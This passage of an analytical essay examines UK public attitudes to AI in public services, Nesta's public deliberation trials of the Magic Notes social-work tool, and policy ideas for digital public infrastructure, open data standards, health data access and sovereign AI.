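The centre starts from a difficult position, according to its own polling. Nesta's *Five essential insights for public sector managers on AI and public trust* reports a survey of 2,050 UK adults by the pollster Opinium in November 2025. Asked to choose between two statements, 41% leaned towards the view that AI is "dangerous and/or unproven" and should not be used in the public sector, while 29% thought it could be transformative and that the public sector should adopt it widely. The first statement combines two worries, and people who think AI is unproven may be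 more willing to see it trialled than people who think it is dangerous.

Opinion also depends on the service. More people supported than opposed AI in healthcare (38% to 31%) and education (36% to 30%), but more opposed than supported it in social care (34% to 29%). People preferred public consultation to leaving the decision to experts by 52% to 20%. Nesta reports in its article that 23% agree that public bodies will use AI responsibly, but in a press release that 40% trust them to do so, and neither explains the difference.

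Nesta's *The AI Social Readiness process* describes the method the centre developed to find out what people think of an AI tool once they know more about it. An independent expert first assesses the tool against a standard list of risks, and the centre turns the assessment into short videos. Small groups watch the videos, discuss the benefits, risks and safeguards with a facilitator, and vote along the way. The centre then publishes a label showing how confident the public is and which safeguards people want, along with a report that includes the developer's reply.

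The first trial, in May and June 2025, involved 144 people and was about Consult, a government tool that analyses responses to public consultations. The second was about Magic Notes, a tool made by the British company Beam. It records social workers' meetings, transcribes them and drafts a summary for the social worker to correct. Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* gives the results. The centre recruited 101 people who broadly reflected the UK population and 36 who were receiving social care. They met in 18 groups for about three and a half hours, online or in London, Manchester and Newcastle, and received £70 or £90 each.

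By the end, 83% of the general public group felt positive about social workers using Magic Notes, as did 75% of the people receiving care. In the general group, 74% thought the benefits outweighed the risks. They worried most about inaccuracy, because the software might mishear strong accents and busy social workers might not check its summaries. When participants could pick up to three safeguards, 89% picked human oversight. Several groups said the centre should have asked them earlier, since more than 100 councils were already trying the tool. According to Nesta, the developers of both tools accepted all the recommendations.

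### What the Magic Notes result can support

None of this shows that Magic Notes works. The expert's information came mainly from Beam's own technical tests and from self-reported surveys and interviews in council pilots. Participants relied heavily on the finding that 93% of social workers in the pilots wanted to keep the tool, so their approval is only as reliable as that evidence. Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* is typical of what councils publish. Social workers in a trial with 20 staff reported saving around 11 hours a week, but reported time savings don't show whether the notes were right or whether anyone received better care.

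The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, interviewed 39 social workers at 17 councils about AI transcription tools. Almost all saw benefits. But councils were measuring efficiency, not the effect on people receiving care, according to Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time*. The institute also found that councils were not fully assessing the risk of bias or invented details in the notes, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*. An invented detail could do serious harm if it went unnoticed in a child's file.

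It is also hard to conclude from the sessions that the wider public accepts Magic Notes. At the start, 46% of participants already trusted public bodies to use AI responsibly, more than in either version of the national figure. Trust rose to 58% by the end, but there was no comparison group, so some of the rise may reflect a pleasant, well-run event. And most people whose social worker uses Magic Notes won't have spent an afternoon learning about it. Peach therefore goes too far in claiming, in the local government magazine The MJ, that Nesta's research "proves" that context can turn fear into "more pragmatic criticism". The sessions do show that many people will approve of a specific tool, with conditions, after hearing the case for it and the risks.

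An experiment at the University of York gives better evidence about one of those conditions. Jed Meers of York Law School and his colleagues randomly gave 1,127 carers one of three descriptions of a social care assessment. In one, the social worker took notes by hand. In another, Magic Notes wrote a summary that the social worker checked, and in the third, nobody checked the summary. Carers were fairly content with the checked version and strongly disliked the unchecked one. They were judging a description rather than their own experience, but they reached that view without a long briefing. Their view matches Nesta's rule that the developer must consult the public again if it removes the human check.

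### Consent to recorded lessons

Recording lessons to study teachers would raise harder questions about consent than recording a social worker's meeting. A person can refuse to be recorded with Magic Notes, and the social worker can dictate notes afterwards instead. In a class of 30, one family's refusal affects the whole recording. Participants in the Magic Notes sessions also doubted whether children could give meaningful consent. If schools left out every class where somebody objected, the remaining lessons might not be typical.

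Schools presumably made the pandemic recordings that Gurumurthy mentions so that pupils could learn from home. Agreeing to that does not mean agreeing to let software compare a teacher's words with exam results. Remote lessons may also reveal little about how a good teacher manages a classroom.

Teachers have their own reason to be wary, because a searchable archive of lessons would make it very easy to slip back into the policing of staff that Gurumurthy rejects. A head teacher could use it to build a case against someone whose poor results were due to bad luck. Teachers who expected this would have good reason to refuse to be recorded, or to perform for the recording.

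Councils typically delete Magic Notes recordings after 30 to 60 days, but exam results may come out many months after a lesson. Schools could keep only the software's counts of what each teacher did and delete the sound and video. That would protect pupils better, but nobody could check later whether the software had misheard a teacher with a strong accent.

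## How the state can shape markets for data and AI

A school or a council can test an AI tool before buying it, but it has little influence over how the companies that make these tools compete, or over who controls the data they use. Gurumurthy discussed this problem in a 2026 episode of Nesta's podcast *The Policy Fix* about what Andy Burnham should do in his first 100 days as prime minister. His guest was his colleague Mallory Durran, a former interim director of the government's Incubator for AI. Gurumurthy mostly asks the questions, and Durran makes most of the proposals.

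They write about digital public infrastructure, the shared digital systems and standards, such as those for identity, payments or data exchange, that public and private services can build on. This falls mainly under market shaping, one of the three roles Gurumurthy and colleagues gave the state in 2024. The aim is digital sovereignty, a country's ability to control or replace the digital systems and data it depends on.

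### One powerful company or a shared layer

Gurumurthy sees "huge potential" in linking data, but he thinks that doing it badly gives a single company too much power. He expects this to cause a backlash, and mentions the GPs who have refused to work with Palantir, the American company that supplies the NHS Federated Data Platform. He also expects a company in that position to keep the gains for itself by locking out others who might have built something useful on the same data.

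Nesta puts the Palantir contract at £330 million and argues that although the government may own the data, foreign companies own the algorithms and interfaces needed to use them. Chatham House, a think tank, accepts that the platform might improve patient care but says the software is not a digital public good. Gurumurthy has a connection to the contract, since he sits on the board of NHS England, which chose Palantir before he joined.

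He would prefer a "very minimal public infrastructure" on which many public and private apps compete. He asks Durran whether companies could agree on the standards themselves, as they did with Bluetooth. She thinks they sometimes can, but that Britain "definitely requires government direction". She credits consumers with making even Apple adopt the USB-C charging cable. But Apple switched after the European Union had legislated for a common charger, so the example better supports her case for government direction.

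Gurumurthy would like an early success with parking, because people hate needing a different app in each place. Some councils already share a standard, but others haven't joined. Durran says this is probably because no governing body can tell them to.

### What an Indian driver keeps

Gurumurthy's favourite example of a minimal public layer is ride-hailing in India. As he tells it, Uber charged drivers a daily commission until new infrastructure let other apps connect with drivers freely. These apps charged no commission, so Uber had to lower its own, and drivers and passengers now keep more of the money.

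He seems to have the charges the wrong way round. Uber usually charged drivers in India a percentage of each fare. It introduced the flat daily fee later, for auto-rickshaws, when rivals were already offering drivers commission-free work. The difference matters to drivers. Suppose, for illustration, that Uber takes 25% of fares, a second app charges 50 rupees a day and a third charges nothing.

| Charging model | Driver keeps from 1,500 rupees of fares | Driver keeps from 160 rupees of fares |
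|---|---|---|
| 25% commission | 1,125 | 120 |
| 50-rupee daily fee | 1,450 | 110 |
| No charge | 1,500 | 160 |

The daily fee leaves a driver much better off on a busy day and slightly worse off on a very bad one. The two models cost the same when fares total 200 rupees.

If competition also cuts the busy day's fares by 10%, passengers save 150 rupees, and a driver who pays the daily fee still keeps 1,300, or 175 more than under the commission. Both gains come from the app's income, which falls from 375 rupees to 50. Customer support and safety checks still cost money, so an app that charges nothing needs another source of income.

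Nesta explains how a shared registry can help a new ride-hailing app get started. Uber verifies its own drivers, and a conventional rival has to repeat that work before it can compete. Platforms on India's Open Network for Digital Commerce also verify their own drivers, but the network keeps a shared registry, and once it admits a platform, every compatible app can trust that platform's drivers. According to Nesta, this is how Namma Yatri, a zero-commission ride-hailing app, emerged without building its own closed system. Durran adds that drivers can take their passenger ratings with them when they change apps. She credits India's rules for taking part in the market more than its technology.

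### Where Britain has most leverage

Gurumurthy asks Durran which parts of the technology Britain needs to own, and which it can realistically do anything about. AI depends on several layers. Electricity powers data centres, and companies rent out the computing power in them as cloud services. The data layer sits above the cloud and consists of the formats organisations use to record information and the protocols that let one system request it from another. The applications people see are on top, along with rules about who may access what.

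Durran sees serious problems in computing power and cloud services. She says Britain doesn't have enough computing power available for Nesta to use the most advanced AI models on sensitive personal data while keeping that data in the country. She also sees no credible British or European competitor to Amazon and Microsoft in cloud services. Nesta calculates that the public sector spends £6 billion a year renting digital infrastructure, largely from three American companies. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) reports that a House of Commons committee has called the reliance on a few big providers an "unacceptable point of weakness".

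She therefore thinks Britain's best opportunity is in the data layer. The government can't easily create a rival to Amazon, but it already has authority over public sector data and can tell suppliers which formats to use. Smaller firms could then write applications that work for many public bodies. Each of the NHS's 209 secondary care organisations currently buys its own core infrastructure, so a small firm may have to adapt its product repeatedly.

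Durran wants Burnham to announce that all public procurement will follow common standards, which technical experts would set for each sector. If a supplier did a poor job, another could take over using the same standards. This is meant to prevent vendor lock-in, where a supplier becomes too costly or difficult to replace.

Nesta has turned the idea into contract terms. Public bodies could retrieve all their data in open formats within 90 days, free of charge. Core services could not rely on one company's formats where no open alternative exists, and software written with public money would be open source. Leaving a supplier on these terms would still have costs, although Nesta calls it "costless". Staff would have to learn a new system, and suppliers might raise their prices to cover the risk of losing the customer. Nesta's own plan includes a fund to help departments pay for the move.

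Standards also can't create a competitor where none exists. A hospital that can easily move its data from Microsoft to Amazon has more bargaining power, but both companies are American. As Nesta points out, the US CLOUD Act keeps infrastructure outsourced to American firms within reach of US law, and the format of the data doesn't change that.

The government also needs people who can write the standards and spot a bad contract. Durran calls technical talent "a national emergency", and Nesta reports that only 4% of civil servants are digital or data specialists, compared with 8% to 12% of private-sector staff. According to Wilton Park's *Leveraging digital public infrastructure for sustainable health system transformation* (2026), participants in an international discussion about health systems similarly concluded that the main obstacle was now the state's capability rather than technology.

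### How open banking works

Durran's model is open banking, which began in Britain in 2018, when regulators required the major banks to adopt common technical standards. For someone with accounts at Lloyds and Barclays to see both balances in one budgeting app, the banks have to record names, dates and balances in the same way, so that the app can read both, and follow common security rules for the connection. The app's maker has to satisfy the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, before it can ask for anyone's data. Once the customer gives permission, each bank sends the information to the app.

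If a better app appears, the customer can switch to it, and neither bank can refuse just to avoid competition. The banks can still buy cloud services from any company that meets the standards. The state sets the terms but doesn't have to run a bank or write an app.

Nesta's *Digital public infrastructure* credits open banking with 15 million users a month and a £4 billion "ecosystem of new providers". Elsewhere Nesta describes the £4 billion differently, as an estimate of what open banking has added to the economy. Durran links the open banking standards to the rise of Monzo and Revolut. Both launched before open banking began in 2018, so it may have helped them grow but doesn't explain why they were founded.

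Gurumurthy says that many people see open banking as "a sort of half-victory". Durran replies that, according to the small firms that connect banks to apps, the quality of the banks' work rose and fell with government pressure. This makes sense, because a bank pays to open up its data and its competitors get much of the benefit. Nesta says similar sharing is still incomplete for pensions, insurance and mortgages.

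The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers require data sharing in industries beyond banking, and the government plans twenty schemes. Judging by open banking, each will need years of enforcement after launch.

### Applying it to health

Durran thinks health is the obvious next step. She says a researcher may have to go through 22 routes to get the data needed to plan a clinical trial, citing a mapping exercise by the research institute Health Data Research UK. She wants hospitals and GPs to use the same approach to data for research. Companies that met strict security standards could then build services for patients, much as authorised firms do in banking.

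Other evidence supports her point about the delays. Wellcome's *Health Data Research Service (HDRS) Digital Ecosystem Analysis*, an independent review led by the firm Emrys Health, cites industry reports that Britain is the second slowest of 18 European countries at setting up trials. Industry-sponsored trials enrolled just over 19,000 people in 2024/25, the fewest in seven years. The reviewers blame the lack of an organisation with a mandate to set standards across the whole system.

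Part of the remedy is already under way. McCool reports in *UK establishes Health Data Research Service to improve NHS data access* that the government and the research charity Wellcome are creating the service, with up to £600 million in funding, to give approved researchers a single point of access to NHS data.

The comparison with banking works well for formats and licences but less well for consent. Durran has two uses in mind. In one, a person with a rare disease in the family chooses an app and lets it use their health data in return for personal advice, which is very like open banking. In the other, researchers study the records of huge numbers of patients. Asking each patient about each study would be impractical, so somebody has to decide on their behalf, and nothing in open banking shows who that should be.

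Mistakes with health data are also harder to put right, because nobody can take back a leaked diagnosis the way a bank can refund stolen money. A genetic condition also reveals something about relatives who never agreed to share anything. The Wellcome review warns that recent breaches show the limits of relying on contracts, and recommends technical controls that give researchers temporary access to secure environments. Open banking sends a copy of the data to the app, whereas in a secure environment the data stay where they are. This seems a much better model for research, although it is less useful to a start-up that wants data to take away.

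Nesta complains that 6,200 GP practices in England each control access to their patients' records. This slows research, but it is also a safeguard, because a GP who distrusts a company can refuse access. A national system that removed this check without replacing it could produce the backlash that Gurumurthy worries about. Understanding Patient Data (2026) calls public confidence a critical part of the NHS's new data programmes, and participants in the Magic Notes sessions wanted to be asked earlier.

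Britain's older systems are a further obstacle. Gurumurthy says India was building on a "greenfield site", whereas Britain had already solved some of the same problems in other ways. Durran agrees that this makes the job harder. After she changed from a student visa to a work visa, the NHS recorded her as two people, and when she went to hospital with a badly cut hand, staff had to ask which of the two she was. She concludes that a national digital ID would not join up records by itself, and that fixing them needn't wait for one.

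The NHS has a poor record on digital projects. According to the Fabian Society's *Anatomy of Success* (2026), Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, told it in 2013 to go paperless by 2018, but it missed the target. Nesta is more hopeful and argues that digital infrastructure can be quick and fairly cheap, citing Brazil's instant payment system, which cost $4 million to build. But Nesta also reports that Britain has spent more than £1 billion over a decade trying to replace the Police National Computer, which dates from 1974, and joining up health records looks more like that project than Brazil's.

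### British AI and foreign models

Good data might attract AI companies to Britain, but it wouldn't give the country a leading model of its own. Gurumurthy asks Durran how optimistic she is about the government's investment in "sovereign AI", meaning AI that Britain can develop and control itself. He says an outside critic would object that "this is tiny and we're late."

Durran concedes both points. ai@cam's *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI*, from the University of Cambridge, puts the government's investment at £2 billion. According to Nesta, a single memorandum with Microsoft commits £9 billion over five years. Britain therefore plans to spend over four times as much on renting from one American company. Durran still thinks it would be silly not to try. She wants more private investment and more willingness to pick a company and back it, because she has seen British AI efforts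 fail for lack of data centres or computing power. This is in tension with her case for open competition, and it raises the old objection that governments are bad at picking winners. Gurumurthy doesn't say whether he agrees with her.

Even if the leading models come from abroad, companies have to accept British terms to train them on NHS records, sell to the NHS or offer financial advice in Britain. The Competition and Markets Authority also has powers to keep markets open to small and medium-sized suppliers, as ai@cam (2026) notes. The terms for using NHS records have to be set before a company gets access, because deleting its copy of the records doesn't remove what the model learned from them.

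But a Californian company can train a general model without any NHS data. British data rules won't determine what that model can do or how carefully its developers test it, and if the terms were too demanding, the company could leave Britain out. The rules therefore give the government much more influence over how hospitals and banks use AI than over what the leading companies build. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) recommends alliances as well as national strengths. That makes sense, since leaving out several countries with the same rules would cost a company more than leaving out Britain alone.

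### Letting people take their AI elsewhere

The essay "How the UK can crest the AI wave", in Nesta's Policy Live 2026 collection, proposes ways to spread power more widely. These are the essayist's ideas, not Gurumurthy's. The essayist is encouraged by the anarchist Peter Kropotkin, who noticed in the 1890s that a hydroelectric plant had allowed 300 French comb-makers to leave their workshops and work at home. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a person, might free people from the big online platforms in a similar way. The danger is that AI companies will use what they know about each customer to make leaving difficult.

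The essayist's first remedy is to require AI companies to make all of a user's past interactions available, in real time and under the user's control, so that another company's assistant could pick up where the old one left off. This portable history would do for AI users what portable ratings do for Indian drivers. One drawback is that people tell assistants about their friends and families, who have no say in where the history goes. Another is that the largest companies might gain most, if people want to move to them.

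The second is people's right to send their own agent to any online service meant for them. An airline couldn't insist that customers search for flights through its own assistant. But it would need to know that the agent had the customer's permission to spend money. The essayist wants a shared public standard for this, and Nesta has separately proposed a network for checking what an AI agent has authority to do. The essayist's proposal is close to Gurumurthy's minimal layer, but he and Durran concentrate on rules for exchanging data, while the essayist would give individuals rights against AI companies.

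The essayist is too confident that the technology favours decentralisation. The essayist argues, in part, that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show "no intrinsic and unavoidable economies of scale in learning", yet later says that only well-funded organisations can afford to create a model. Running a model at home does give people independence, but only as long as those organisations keep releasing new ones for free.

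The last proposal is that when public bodies buy AI for health, education and local government, the resulting data and models should stay under public control. How much control this gives them depends on what they buy. If a council pays a company to adapt an open-weight model to its own records, it can keep the adapted model and hire someone else to run it. If the company adapts a closed American model instead, the council can keep its data but will still have to rent the model.
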